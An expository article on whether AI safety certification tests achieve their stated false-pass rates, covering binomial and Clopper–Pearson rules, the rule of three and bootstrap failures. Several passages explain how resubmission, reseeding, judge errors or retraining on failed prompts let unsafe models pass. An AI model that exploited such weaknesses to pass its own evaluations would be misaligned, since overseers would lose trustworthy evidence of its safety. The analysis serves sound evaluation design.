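# Checking whether an AI safety test really achieves its claimed error rate

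## What the error rate of a safety test means

A safety test for an artificial intelligence (AI) model checks whether the model misbehaves rarely enough to release. The tester runs the model on a sample of prompts or tasks, counts the failures, and applies a rule to decide whether the model passes. The result can be wrong because an unsafe model may happen to behave well on the sample. Designers of formal tests therefore usually state an error rate. If the stated rate is 5%, the test should pass an unsafe model at most 5% of the time.

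A safety test's stated error rate is a claim about the test procedure, and it can be false. It depends on assumptions about how the tester drew the prompts, scored the answers and set the decision rule. If one of these assumptions fails, the real error rate can be several times the stated one, and the test results may show no sign of it. For the simplest tests, anyone can check the claim with a pocket calculator.

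### Certification as a hypothesis test

A certification starts from the highest failure rate that will be tolerated, called the limit. Choosing the limit is a value judgement. Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that a competent authority should make it, and they point out that no major regulatory framework for AI quantifies acceptable risk. In aviation, a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per hour of operation. Here we use a limit of 1% to keep the arithmetic simple.

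A limit on the failure rate means little until the tester defines what counts as one trial. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, choosing the most likely word at each step. When it gave 10,000 sampled answers to each, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Under a 2% limit, the model would pass if a trial were one answer chosen the first way, but fail if a trial were 10,000 sampled answers to the same request.

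Once the limit and the trial are defined, certification becomes a hypothesis test. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) take as the null hypothesis that the true failure rate is at or above the limit, so the model counts as unsafe until there is strong enough evidence against that. The tester can make two kinds of error. A *false pass* is certifying a model whose true failure rate is at or above the limit, and a *false alarm* is refusing to certify one whose rate is below it.

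The traditional names for these errors can mislead because their meaning depends on which hypothesis is the null. Feng and colleagues call the false pass a Type I error. In factory inspection, where the null hypothesis is that the lot is acceptable, it is the Type II error, or "consumer's risk", as in *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, a handbook page from NIST, the US standards institute. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also treats acceptable risk as the null hypothesis. Readers need to know which hypothesis a safety paper treats as the null before they can interpret "Type I error" or "false positive" in it.

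The *nominal level* is the false-pass rate that the procedure claims. The *actual false-pass rate* of a given unsafe model is the share of repeated certifications in which that model would pass. Different unsafe models pass at different rates, and nobody knows beforehand which one will arrive, so statisticians judge the procedure by the worst of them. Writing L for the limit and p for the true failure rate, the test's *size* is

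size = the largest value of P(pass | p) over all p ≥ L,

and the claim of 5% is true if the size is at most 5%. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, define a valid test of a dangerous capability in just this way. An average over unsafe models would be a kinder standard, but it would depend on a guess about which unsafe models developers submit.

For a rule of the form "pass if there are at most c failures", it is enough to check the *boundary case*, the model whose failure probability p is exactly at the limit, because no other unsafe model is more likely to pass. Each trial can be treated as drawing a random number between 0 and 1, with the model failing when the number is below p. For the same draws, raising p can turn successes into failures but never the reverse, so the failure count cannot fall and the chance of passing cannot rise.

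The error rate is harder to work out when a model's safety depends on several numbers. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study tasks that an AI agent, a model acting through tools, must complete in stages, where the tester tries each stage separately. Suppose a task has two stages, and an agent is unsafe if it has a 1% or greater chance of getting through both in one run. An agent that succeeds at each stage 10% of the time is on the boundary, and so is one that succeeds 50% of the time at the first and 2% at the second. With 15 trials per stage, the first agent has a clean record, meaning no successes at either stage, in 0.9^30, or 4.2%, of audits. The second has a clean record in about 2 audits out of 100,000. The worst case is still on the boundary, but the boundary is now a curve, and the tester has to find the point on it where a clean record is most probable.

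### The exact calculation

Suppose the trials are independent and each fails with the same probability p. The number of failures X in n trials then follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of passing a rule that allows c failures is

P(X ≤ c) = Σ (n choose k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over k from 0 to c.

If the rule allows no failures, this simplifies to (1 − p)^n. At the 1% boundary, 299 trials give 0.99^299, or 4.95%, while 298 give just over 5%. A 5% claim therefore needs at least 299 trials with no failures. Allowing one failure raises the minimum to 473 trials. A model at the boundary then has a 0.86% chance of no failures and a 4.12% chance of exactly one, for a total of 4.98%.

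Inspectors plot the chance of passing against the true defect rate. NIST describes this plot, called an operating characteristic curve, as the main tool for examining a sampling plan. The curves for the two rules above are as follows.

| True failure rate | Passes with 0 failures in 299 | Passes with at most 1 failure in 473 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.05% | 86.1% | 97.6% |
| 0.1% | 74.1% | 91.8% |
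| 0.2% | 55.0% | 75.6% |
| 0.5% | 22.3% | 31.5% |
| 1% (the limit) | 4.95% | 4.98% |
| 2% | 0.24% | 0.08% |

Both rules meet the claimed 5% error rate, but they differ in how often they reject safe models. When a model's failure rate is a tenth of the limit, the first rule wrongly rejects it 26% of the time and the second 8%. Neither rule helps much near the limit. A model that fails 0.99% of the time is safe by definition, yet the first rule rejects it about 95% of the time.

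Because failures come in whole numbers, a test's actual error rate seldom equals the nominal one. HarmBench, another public benchmark, has 400 prompts. With 400 trials and a 1% limit on the failure rate, a rule that allows one failure passes a model exactly at the limit 9.0% of the time, which is too often, so the tester must allow none. The actual false-pass rate is then 1.8%, well below the claimed rate. This puts the developer at a disadvantage, because a model with a 0.1% failure rate now passes only 67% of the time, less often than with 299 trials.

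A tester also has to fix the rule before seeing the results. Suppose a tester plans 299 trials, sees one failure, and extends the run to 473, passing the model if there are no more failures. Each rule alone passes the boundary model at most 5% of the time, but using the second as a fallback raises this to 7.6%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues make the general point that a rule chosen after looking at the responses needs its own calibration.

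### The Clopper–Pearson bound and the rule of three

Most testers pass a model if the upper 95% confidence bound on its failure rate is below the limit. The standard exact bound is that of Clopper and Pearson (1934). *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) describes it as an inverted binomial test. If the tester sees x failures, the upper bound is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%. Passing the model when this bound is below 1% is equivalent to the counting rule already described. One failure in 473 trials gives a bound just under 1%, and one in 299 gives about 1.6%.

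The bound's *coverage*, the share of repeated samples in which it lies at or above the true rate, never drops below 95%. It is often higher, which is why some statisticians find the method wasteful. The guarantee carries over directly to certification. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, contains a proof that a Clopper–Pearson rule passes a substandard agent with probability no greater than the nominal level, given independent trials. In practice the framework uses the Wilson interval, an approximation with similar coverage. The accuracy of such an approximation depends on the case. For example, a one-sided 95% Wilson bound falls below 1% after 268 trials without a failure, but a model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has a 6.8% chance of producing that result, which is above the nominal 5%.

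The Wald interval, the approximation in most introductory textbooks, does far worse. It adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the observed failure rate. With 299 trials, its one-sided 95% bound is below 1% even after one failure, so the boundary model, whose true failure rate is exactly 1%, passes 19.9% of the time instead of the nominal 5%. After no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the bound is also zero, whatever the number of trials. Twenty trials without a failure would therefore be enough to certify a model, and the boundary model would pass that test 82% of the time.

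With no failures, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost 3. This approximation is called the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without complications. If none of n patients has a complication, the risk could still be as high as 3/n, for n above 30. AI testers use the rule to plan sample sizes. The design of *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act on networks, calls for a few hundred runs per condition before anyone may claim that damage occurs less than 1% of the time.

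Kaur applied these calculations to eight evaluation suites to find how often a model with a given harm rate would produce no harmful outputs. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass StrongREJECT's 313 prompts 73.1% of the time and the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, 59.4% of the time. It would still pass the largest suite, which has 2,100 prompts, 12.2% of the time. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, and reducing it below 1% takes 4,603. For a harm rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough to bring the chance below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have that many. A run with no harmful outputs also supports an upper bound on the model's harm rate, which is 0.57% for 520 prompts and 0.14% for 2,100.

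Kaur's figures depend only on the size of each suite and treat the prompts as independent, so they do not rank the suites by quality. One of the eight suites measures needless refusals, and another is a multiple-choice quiz. But the shortfall at low rates follows from arithmetic, and it matters for published claims. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, set up the same one-sided test for dangerous capabilities and found that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent had too few trials to support the thresholds their policy claims implied.

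### The share of certified models that are unsafe

A false-pass rate of 5% means that the test passes 5% of the unsafe models it is given. The share of certified models that are unsafe is a different figure, because it also depends on how many of the models developers submit are unsafe.

Suppose a test is run on 1,000 models, of which 100 are unsafe boundary cases and 900 are safe. If it passes 5% of the boundary cases and 60% of the safe models, it certifies 5 unsafe models and 540 safe ones, so about 0.9% of the certified models are unsafe. If half of the 1,000 are boundary cases, the same test certifies 25 unsafe models and 300 safe ones, and the unsafe share rises to 7.7%. With 900 boundary cases the share is 43%, even though the false-pass rate is still 5%.

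In medicine, it is well known that when a condition is rare, most positive results can be false even if the test seldom flags healthy people. *The First Positive* (2022) gives the example of a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If a test never flags a healthy person, everyone it flags has the condition, but if it wrongly flags even one healthy person in 13,000, only 4.9% of the people it flags have it.

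The same caution applies to confidence bounds. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the zero-failure bound for software that flags AI-written text, and notes that the bound doesn't give a probability distribution for the true error rate. A regulator who wants such a probability must supply prior odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur shows how much a clean result lowers those odds, comparing a model at the limit with one that fails half as often. At a 1% limit, 299 prompts without a failure satisfy the 5% standard, but it takes 458 to cut the odds tenfold and 915 to cut them a hundredfold.

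### Where the arithmetic stops

These calculations assume independent trials, one common failure probability and a correct yes-or-no score. Few real procedures meet all three assumptions. Benchmarks often include many prompts written from one template, and a model that fails one of them tends to fail the others. If prompts from the same template always pass or fail together, 300 prompts from 30 templates amount to 30 trials, and the boundary model passes 74% of the time. For milder clustering, Kaur uses the design effect from survey statistics, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 300 prompts provide roughly as much information as 158 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a first approximation because correcting the variance does not make the distribution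 binomial.

Scoring also introduces errors. The specifications in *Lumos* (2025), a system for certifying language models, require 1,000 samples and a Clopper–Pearson bound at 95% confidence, with an external judge marking each response safe or unsafe. The bound accounts for sampling error but not for the judge's mistakes. If a judge misses half of all failures, a model with a failure rate at the 1% limit appears to have a rate of 0.5%, and the 299-trial rule passes it 22% of the time.

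Other procedures produce a score instead of a failure count, for example by weighting failures by severity or averaging several benchmarks. Such a score does not follow a binomial distribution, and different patterns of failure can produce the same score but have different chances of passing. Testers therefore use approximate pass marks, often from the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result varies by repeatedly drawing samples from the existing data.

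Retries also raise the chance of passing. A developer who may submit the same boundary model three times, on 299 fresh prompts each time, has about a 14% chance of getting a certificate. If the developer retrains the model between attempts on the prompts it failed, the chance of a pass depends on what the retraining does, and the binomial formula can't be used to calculate it.

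## How the bootstrap sets a pass mark and when its error rate is right

The bootstrap can set a pass mark when the binomial formula doesn't apply to the scores. Efron introduced it in *Bootstrap Methods* (1979) as a way to estimate the sampling distribution of a statistic from one random sample of an unknown population.

### From resamples to a pass mark

Suppose a tester has run a model on n prompts and given each answer a failure score. The simplest bootstrap certificate with a nominal level of 5% takes five steps:

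1. Draw n items at random from the n tested ones, with replacement. Some items will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the overall failure score of this resample, using the same formula as for the original data.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times, say 1,000.
4. Sort the resulting scores and take the 95th percentile as the upper bound on the true score.
5. Pass the model if the bound lies below the limit.

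The tester wants to know how far a sample's score tends to fall from the true score, which is unknown. Beran's *Bootstrap asymptotics* describes an artificial "bootstrap world" in which the estimate from the data is the truth. In that world the true score is the score the tester observed, and a computer can generate any number of samples. The steps above assume that scores scatter around the truth in the real world as they do in the bootstrap world.

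*The Bootstrap*, a textbook chapter, describes two errors in a bootstrap result. One comes from treating the sample as the population, and drawing more resamples does not reduce it. The other, Monte Carlo error, comes from drawing only some of the possible resamples. The chapter says that choosing how many to draw is a hard mathematical problem, but that about 300 is customary for estimating a variance and somewhat more for percentiles.

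A thousand resamples can be far too few for a certificate. Suppose the limit is 5% and a model fails 2 of 100 trials. Of all possible resamples, 94.9% contain four failures or fewer, just short of the required 95%, so the exact 95th percentile is five failures and the model doesn't pass. With only 1,000 resamples, it passes about half the time. As a result, a model whose true failure rate is exactly 5% passes the test about 7.7% of the time, compared with 3.7% under unlimited resampling. If the tester may rerun the resampling with new random seeds until the model passes, its pass rate approaches 11.8%.

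### Variants

The procedure above is the percentile bootstrap. *The Bootstrap* describes it as seldom used because its coverage is often wrong, and presents several alternatives.

The studentized bootstrap, or bootstrap-t, measures each resample's deviation in units of that resample's own standard error. If S is the observed score and S* the score of a resample, the tester computes

t* = (S* − S) / se*

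for every resample, where se* is the standard error calculated within it. The upper bound is S − q × se, where se is the standard error in the original data and q is the 5th percentile of the t* values. Since q is negative, the bound lies above S.

The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, BCa for short, keeps the sorted list of scores from the percentile method but may read off a different percentile. For a nominal 95% upper bound it uses the percentile

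Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + 1.645) / (1 − a(z₀ + 1.645)) ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The constant z₀ corrects for a difference between the observed score and the median of the resampled scores. The constant a, called the acceleration, allows for a standard error that changes with the true score. If both are zero, the formula gives the ordinary 95th percentile.

The other variants change how the tester draws the data. A parametric bootstrap fits a probability model to the results and simulates new data from it, which helps only if the model is right. A cluster bootstrap draws whole groups, such as all prompts from one template, so items that tend to fail together stay together.

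### An example with 300 trials

The error rate of a bootstrap certificate is easiest to check when each trial either passes or fails. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2019) note in *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size* that the number of failures in a resample then has a known distribution. If a model fails y of n trials, the resampled failure count is binomial with n trials and failure probability y/n. The percentile and parametric bootstraps coincide, and calculating the pass mark requires no resampling.

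In a test with 300 independent trials, a limit of 5% corresponds to 15 failures. If the model fails 9 trials, the resampled failure counts are binomial with a failure probability of 3%. About 96.1% of them are 14 or lower, but only 92.9% are 13 or lower, so the 95th percentile is 14 failures, or 4.7%, and the model passes the test. If the model fails 10 trials, 92.0% of the resampled counts are 14 or lower and 95.4% are 15 or lower. The 95th percentile is then 15 failures, or exactly 5%, which isn't below the limit, so the model fails the test.

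The percentile bootstrap thus passes a model if it fails at most 9 of the 300 trials. A boundary model does this 6.5% of the time, so the test's size is above the nominal 5%. The other methods give these pass marks, assuming enough resamples to make Monte Carlo error negligible.

| Most failures allowed in 300 | Boundary model passes | Methods that set this pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.6% | BCa, counting tied resamples as below the observed score |
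| 8 | 3.4% | Clopper–Pearson; studentized bootstrap; BCa, splitting ties evenly |
| 9 | 6.5% | Percentile bootstrap; Wald; BCa, leaving ties out |
| 10 | 11.2% | Percentile bootstrap, if a bound equal to the limit counts as a pass |

Details that a test report might omit make a large difference here. Changing "below the limit" to "at or below the limit" raises the percentile method's false-pass rate from 6.5% to 11.2%. The BCa method depends on how the software treats resamples whose score equals the observed one, though such ties are rare with continuous data.

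The percentile method is too lenient in this example because it underestimates the spread. A model that fails 9 times has an observed rate of 3%, and the rate varies across bootstrap resamples with a standard deviation of 0.98 percentage points. For a boundary model, the true standard deviation is 1.26 points. A lucky sample makes an unsafe model's results look both better and less variable. The studentized bootstrap partly corrects for this. Resamples with few failures have small standard errors, which makes their t* values strongly negative and raises the upper bound. After 9 failures, its bound is about 5.5%, compared with 4.7% for the percentile method. It becomes unusable at one or two failures because many resamples contain no failures and have a standard error of zero.

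### Conditions for validity

The bootstrap is *consistent* if its distribution approaches the true sampling distribution as the sample grows. Bickel and Freedman (1981), in *Some Asymptotic Theory for the Bootstrap*, proved this for many statistics, including t-statistics and quantiles, and gave counterexamples. Four conditions cover most cases that matter for a safety test.

The units the tester resamples must be independent. Drawing prompts one by one treats them as independent, so if the real prompts come in clusters, the bootstrap understates the variation.

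The score must have a finite variance, which is always true of yes-or-no scores but may not be true of costs. Taddy, Lopes and Gardner (2016), in *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions*, studied spending in 174 groups of eBay users. In the most typical group, fewer than 0.05% of users spent more than $2,000, yet they accounted for 20% of the spending. For two-thirds of the groups, the fitted tail of the distribution implied an infinite variance, in which case the ordinary bootstrap is inconsistent for the mean. A safety score that adds up the financial damage an agent does could also have an infinite variance.

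The score must also depend smoothly on the distribution of results. For a function of averages, *The Bootstrap* requires a continuous derivative that isn't zero at the true averages. The absolute value function violates this at zero, where it has a kink. A kink causes false passes only if an unsafe model lies on or near it. A score defined as the absolute gap between failure rates in two languages has its kink at a gap of zero, far from a limit of, say, two percentage points. The highest failure rate among several categories is more of a problem, because it has a kink wherever two categories tie for the highest, including where the tied rates equal the limit.

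Finally, the limiting distribution must change continuously near the true parameter value, because the bootstrap simulates data from an estimate that is always slightly off. Beran's general argument for consistency requires the estimate to converge to the true value, and the sampling distributions to approach the same limit along every sequence of parameter values that converges to the true value. Horowitz (2018), in *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*, gives a simple example of failure. Suppose a population average can't be negative, and the analyst replaces negative estimates with zero. If the true average is positive, the estimate is approximately normal in large samples and the bootstrap works. If the true average is exactly zero, about half of the estimates equal zero, and the bootstrap doesn't reproduce their distribution.

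A linear statistic is an average of some function of each observation, and a failure rate is one example. *Bootstrap, wild bootstrap, and asymptotic normality* (Mammen, 1992) shows that for linear statistics the bootstrap is consistent in exactly those cases where a normal curve, with its variance estimated from the data, is also a valid approximation. A tester therefore can't use the percentile bootstrap to fix a case where the normal approximation fails. In the 300-trial example, the percentile bootstrap sets the same pass mark as the Wald rule, which relies on that approximation.

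Mammen's example of the bootstrap breaking down resembles safety testing. If each of n trials fails with probability 1/n, the number of failures tends to a Poisson distribution with a mean of one, and the sample contains no failures about 37% of the time. When that happens, every resample also has none, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty.

The equivalence doesn't extend to nonlinear statistics. *On the failure of the bootstrap for Chatterjee's rank correlation* (Lin and Han, 2023) shows that the bootstrap is inconsistent for a measure of dependence that compares each observation with its neighbour in a sorted list, even though the measure is asymptotically normal. Resampling creates duplicates, and a duplicate matches its neighbour perfectly. In simulations with up to 10,000 observations, nominal 95% bootstrap intervals centred on the observed value never contained the true value. Centring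 them on the mean of the resampled values raised coverage to between 77% and 92%, depending on the strength of the dependence, but coverage did not clearly improve with larger samples. Lin and Han note a similar failure for an estimator that matches each subject with its nearest neighbours, so the bootstrap would need a separate check for a safety score that pairs each prompt with its closest harmless counterpart.

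### Validity for each model and for all models

A consistency proof usually fixes one true distribution and shows that the error becomes small as the sample grows, but the sample size needed may depend on that distribution. Statisticians call this *pointwise* validity. A certificate needs *uniform* validity, where one sample size is large enough for every unsafe model, because the tester doesn't know in advance which unsafe model they will test.

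If the limit on average financial loss is $10 per task, an agent that loses $60,000 once in 6,000 tasks is a boundary case. It has a 95% chance of losing nothing in 300 tasks, in which case every resample has a loss of zero and the agent passes. Running 100,000 tasks would expose this agent, but an agent that loses $20 million once in 2 million tasks is also a boundary case, and it would pass the larger test 95% of the time. The bootstrap is consistent for each of these agents because their losses have finite variance, but for every sample size some unsafe agent nearly always passes.

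Romano and Shaikh (2012), in *On the Uniform Asymptotic Validity of Subsampling and the Bootstrap*, give conditions that rule this out. For means, they limit how much of the variance can come from rare, extreme values, and this limit must hold across all the distributions under consideration. They also cite Bahadur and Savage's 1956 result that no useful test has a valid error rate if the class of possible distributions is rich enough. A better resampling method therefore can't solve the problem of the agents with rare losses. The tester has to justify an assumption about the possible losses, for example from the permissions the agent holds.

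The bootstrap is more reliable for yes-or-no scores than some theorems suggest. Wang (2013), in *A note on bootstrap confidence intervals for proportions*, proved that the worst-case coverage of a percentile interval for a proportion is zero at any sample size, but this worst case occurs near a failure rate of zero or one. For example, a model that fails once in 10,000 attempts has a 97% chance of no failures in 300 trials, which would put the upper bound at zero, below the true rate. This error is not a false pass, because the model is safe under a 5% limit. Romano and Shaikh show that uniform validity returns if the possible rates stay a fixed distance away from zero and one. A counting rule with a fixed limit needs only that the error rate converges to the claimed rate when the true failure rate equals the limit.

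The problem comes back when the limit is too small for the number of trials. With a limit of 0.1% and 300 trials, the percentile bootstrap passes a model whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit 74% of the time.

The bootstrap can fail less visibly for scores that pool information across categories. Beran's example is the James–Stein estimator, which improves the estimates of several averages by pulling them towards a common point. The usual bootstrap converges correctly for every set of true averages except the point towards which the estimates are pulled. Convergence is also slow near that point, and Beran calls pointwise limits "highly deceptive" in such cases. Beran's separate paper *Diagnosing Bootstrap Success* proposes graphical checks for whether the bootstrap is trustworthy in a given analysis.

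### How fast the error shrinks

Even where the bootstrap is valid, its error rate is only approximately right in a finite sample. *The Bootstrap* calls a bound first-order accurate if its coverage error shrinks like n^(−1/2), where n is the number of trials, and second-order accurate if it shrinks like 1/n. Quadrupling the trials therefore halves the error of a first-order accurate bound and quarters that of a second-order accurate one. For smooth statistics and continuous data, one-sided percentile bounds are first-order accurate, like those from the normal approximation, while one-sided studentized and BCa bounds are second-order accurate.

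The studentized bootstrap is more accurate than the normal approximation because it corrects for skewness. Safety scores are usually skewed, since most answers score zero and a few score high. The normal curve is symmetric, so the leading error of the approximation is a skewness term of size n^(−1/2). A studentized score has the same limiting distribution whatever the population, so the bootstrap only has to estimate the correction for skewness. The relative error of that estimate is about n^(−1/2), which leaves an overall error of about 1/n. The percentile method doesn't studentize the score, so it doesn't have this advantage.

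A certificate uses only the upper end of the interval, so good two-sided coverage doesn't establish that the certificate's false-pass rate is right. In two-sided coverage, the leading errors at the two ends cancel, so even the percentile interval is second-order accurate.

These rates describe large samples. In small ones, better coverage can come with much longer intervals. *The Bootstrap* reports a simulation with samples of 20 from a skewed Weibull distribution, where nominal 90% two-sided intervals for the mean covered it 73% of the time with the percentile method and 83% with the studentized one. The studentized intervals were about twice as long, which in a certification would mean more false alarms. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) examines another studentized version, which gives every observation a random positive weight so none drops out of a resample.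 Its intervals remain valid in large samples, but the one-sided ones lose their second-order accuracy, and coverage in small samples is not very good.

Pass/fail data weaken the theory further. The proofs of second-order accuracy use the Cramér condition, which, as Horowitz explains, holds for continuous data but not for discrete data. For data on evenly spaced values, *The Bootstrap* gives the size of the remaining error. The largest gap between the true distribution of the standardised mean and its bootstrap estimate is approximately

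h / (σ√(2πn)),

where h is the spacing between values and σ is their standard deviation. For yes-or-no scores at a 5% failure rate, h is 1 and σ is 0.218, so the gap with 300 trials is about 0.106. This is almost the same as the probability of the most likely count, 15 failures, which is 10.5%. The gap is smaller in the tail, where the pass mark lies, but it shrinks at the same slow rate.

No refinement of the bootstrap can remove this obstacle, because a pass mark must be a whole number of failures. In the 300-trial example, the available false-pass rates closest to 5% are 3.4% and 6.5%. The double bootstrap, which uses a second layer of resampling to adjust the nominal level, can only produce one or the other.

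Severity scores that can take any value between 0 and 1 avoid the whole-number problem, but they may still contain little information. Suppose 99% of the answers score exactly zero and the rest have continuous scores. This distribution satisfies the Cramér condition, so the studentized bootstrap is second-order accurate with enough data. But 300 trials would give only about three non-zero scores from which to estimate the skewness.

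## Where the bootstrap fails in safety testing

The bootstrap can only redraw what the tester has already observed. The important events in safety testing are rare, so a sample may contain few or none of them, and the resamples then vary too little. Dependence between trials causes the same problem. A different resampling method fixes some of these failures, but others require an exact bound or an assumption from outside the data.

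### No observed failures

The bootstrap draws from the observed frequencies, so it gives an unseen failure a probability of zero. If a model fails none of its trials, every resample is also free of failures, and the upper bound on its failure rate is zero however few trials there were. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites work in reliability engineering that describes a zero estimate for unseen events as inadequate for risk-averse decisions.

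Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, ran into this problem in their own test. They altered language models' internal activations to correct decisions about when to use a tool, and before the final evaluation they fixed ten conditions that a correction had to meet. One condition was that the bootstrap's upper 95% bound on the share of right decisions that the correction made wrong had to be at most 5%. On Qwen3-8B, the correction made none of 211 right decisions wrong. The bootstrap bound was 0%, while the exact Clopper–Pearson bound was 1.41%. Li and Li point out that their condition could not fail once the count was zero.

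The exact bound also meets the 5% limit, so the verdict on Qwen3-8B does not change. But a separate classifier chose when to apply the correction, and it selected only 6 of the 211 decisions. For those six, the exact upper bound is 39.3%, while a bootstrap bound would again be zero. Li and Li calculate that meeting a 5% limit on the decisions selected for correction would require at least 59 of them if none were spoiled, 93 if one was, 124 if two were and 153 if three were.

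Suppose a tester runs 200 trials and uses the percentile bootstrap to check whether a model's failure rate is below 1%. If the model fails once, the 95th percentile of the resamples is three failures, or 1.5%, so a model passes only if it never fails. A model whose true failure rate is exactly 1% does this with probability 0.99^200, so the false-pass rate is 13.4% rather than the nominal 5%. The exact upper bound after 200 trials without a failure is 1.49%, so no model can pass under the exact method with only 200 trials.

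Adding trials doesn't steadily reduce the bootstrap's error. With 300 trials, a model still passes only if it has no failures, and the boundary model, whose true failure rate is exactly 1%, passes 4.9% of the time. With 301 trials, a model can fail once and pass, because the bootstrap's upper bound is then three failures in 301, or 0.997%, which is just below the 1% limit. The boundary model's chance of passing jumps to 19.6%.

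For independent pass/fail trials, the natural fix is to use the exact bound. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), a study of how to stop models from reciting their training data, warns that a bootstrap over all zeros doesn't establish zero risk. It gives the exact one-sided upper limit for 998 clean trials as 0.300%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the exact method's lower bound is often zero when harmful outputs are rare. The lower bound then provides little information about the minimum risk, but a certificate needs only the upper bound.

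Another option is to smooth the data. The preferred bootstrap in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) adds one artificial failure and one artificial success, because the ordinary percentile interval behaves erratically near rates of zero and one. One way to apply this to a model with y failures in n trials is to let each resampled trial fail with probability (y + 1)/(n + 2). After 200 trials without a failure, the upper bound is 1.5%, close to the exact figure. The method is still approximate. With 601 trials and a 1% limit, a model can pass with up to two failures, so one whose true failure rate is exactly 1% passes 6.1% of the time.

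### The worst output found

Red-teamers, who search for prompts that make a model misbehave, often report the worst output they found. If each output has a severity score, the worst output's score is the sample maximum, and the bootstrap gets its distribution wrong at every sample size.

The proof is short. Suppose n outputs all have different scores. One random draw misses the worst output with probability 1 − 1/n, and all n draws of a resample miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)^n. The resampled maximum therefore equals the sample maximum with probability

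1 − (1 − 1/n)^n.

The logarithm of (1 − 1/n)^n is −1 − 1/(2n) − 1/(3n²) − …, which tends to −1 as n grows. The probability that a bootstrap resample of n outputs includes a given output therefore decreases toward 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%. It is 65.1% for 10 outputs and 63.4% for 100.

Horowitz presents Bickel and Freedman's version of an example where the bootstrap fails, in which scores are spread evenly between zero and an unknown upper limit. A sample's maximum almost surely falls short of that limit. In large samples, the shortfall multiplied by the sample size n has an exponential distribution, which gives a shortfall of exactly zero a probability of zero. The bootstrap gives it a probability of 63.2%.

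A safety certificate based on the bootstrap can be worthless. No resample can contain a worse output than the original sample, and most resamples include the sample's worst output, so the bootstrap's upper bound is the sample maximum. Suppose severity runs from 0 to 10, the limit is 8, and a model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 8. The model is a boundary case because its worst possible score equals the limit, yet every sample maximum is below 8, so the model always passes.

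If the tester knew that the scores were evenly spread, multiplying the maximum of 300 outputs by 1.01 would give a valid 95% bound. Testers rarely know the shape of the distribution, but they can still use the zero-failure formula to bound the share of outputs that are worse than the worst one found. After 299 independent outputs, they can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of outputs would score higher. This claim applies to outputs drawn in the same way as the sample, so it doesn't hold for a red team that adapts each prompt to the last answer, because its outputs are not independent draws.

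The same difficulty arises when a developer wants to predict rare behaviour after release. Suppose the test covers 1,000 outputs and the model will produce a million for its users. The bootstrap can draw a million outputs with replacement from the 1,000, but none will be worse than the worst in the test. If all the outputs are independent, come from the same distribution and never tie in score, the probability that the worst released output is worse than the worst tested one is 1,000,000/1,001,000, or 99.9%.

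Extreme-value methods fit a curve to the largest observations, often several dozen of them, and extend it beyond the data. Litvinova and Silvapulle (2020), in *Consistency of full-sample bootstrap for estimating high-quantile, tail probability, and tail index*, prove that the ordinary bootstrap is valid for such estimates. The counterexample of the sample maximum doesn't apply because these estimates depend on many large observations. The paper's example estimates the probability of a loss above 300 million kroner from 2,156 Danish fire insurance claims, none of which is that large.

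The proof requires the tail to follow a regular pattern, so that moderately extreme values predict more extreme ones. This assumption may be reasonable for fire damage, but it is harder to defend for a language model, which may behave acceptably on all ordinary prompts and very badly on one unusual kind. If the test contains no prompts of that kind, the largest observed scores provide no information about that failure.

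### Scores cut off at zero

Some safety tests measure uplift, meaning how much more harm people could do with the model than without it. The estimate may be negative by chance, and a tester who thinks negative uplift is impossible may report it as zero. If the true uplift is exactly zero, it lies on the boundary of the values the tester allows, and the bootstrap is inconsistent.

The resamples depend too much on where the original estimate happened to fall. Negative estimates are reported as zero, so if true uplift is zero, half of all real samples give a score of zero. But 84% of the resamples give zero if the original estimate, before the cut-off, was one standard error below zero, and only 16% do if it was one standard error above. Collecting more data shrinks the standard error but leaves these percentages unchanged.

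What this does to the false-pass rate depends on the type of bootstrap. The percentile method comes to no harm, because setting negative scores to zero doesn't change the order of the resamples. The basic bootstrap, another common variant, computes how far each resampled score lies from the observed one, takes the 5th percentile of these differences, and subtracts it from the observed score. After a reported score of zero, its upper bound is also zero for any estimate that isn't far below the cut-off, and it stays at zero for those that are. With approximately normal estimates and a nominal level of 5%, a model whose true uplift equals the limit passes as follows:

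- 31% of the time if the limit is one standard error above zero;
- 16% if it is two standard errors above zero;
- 6.7% if it is three.

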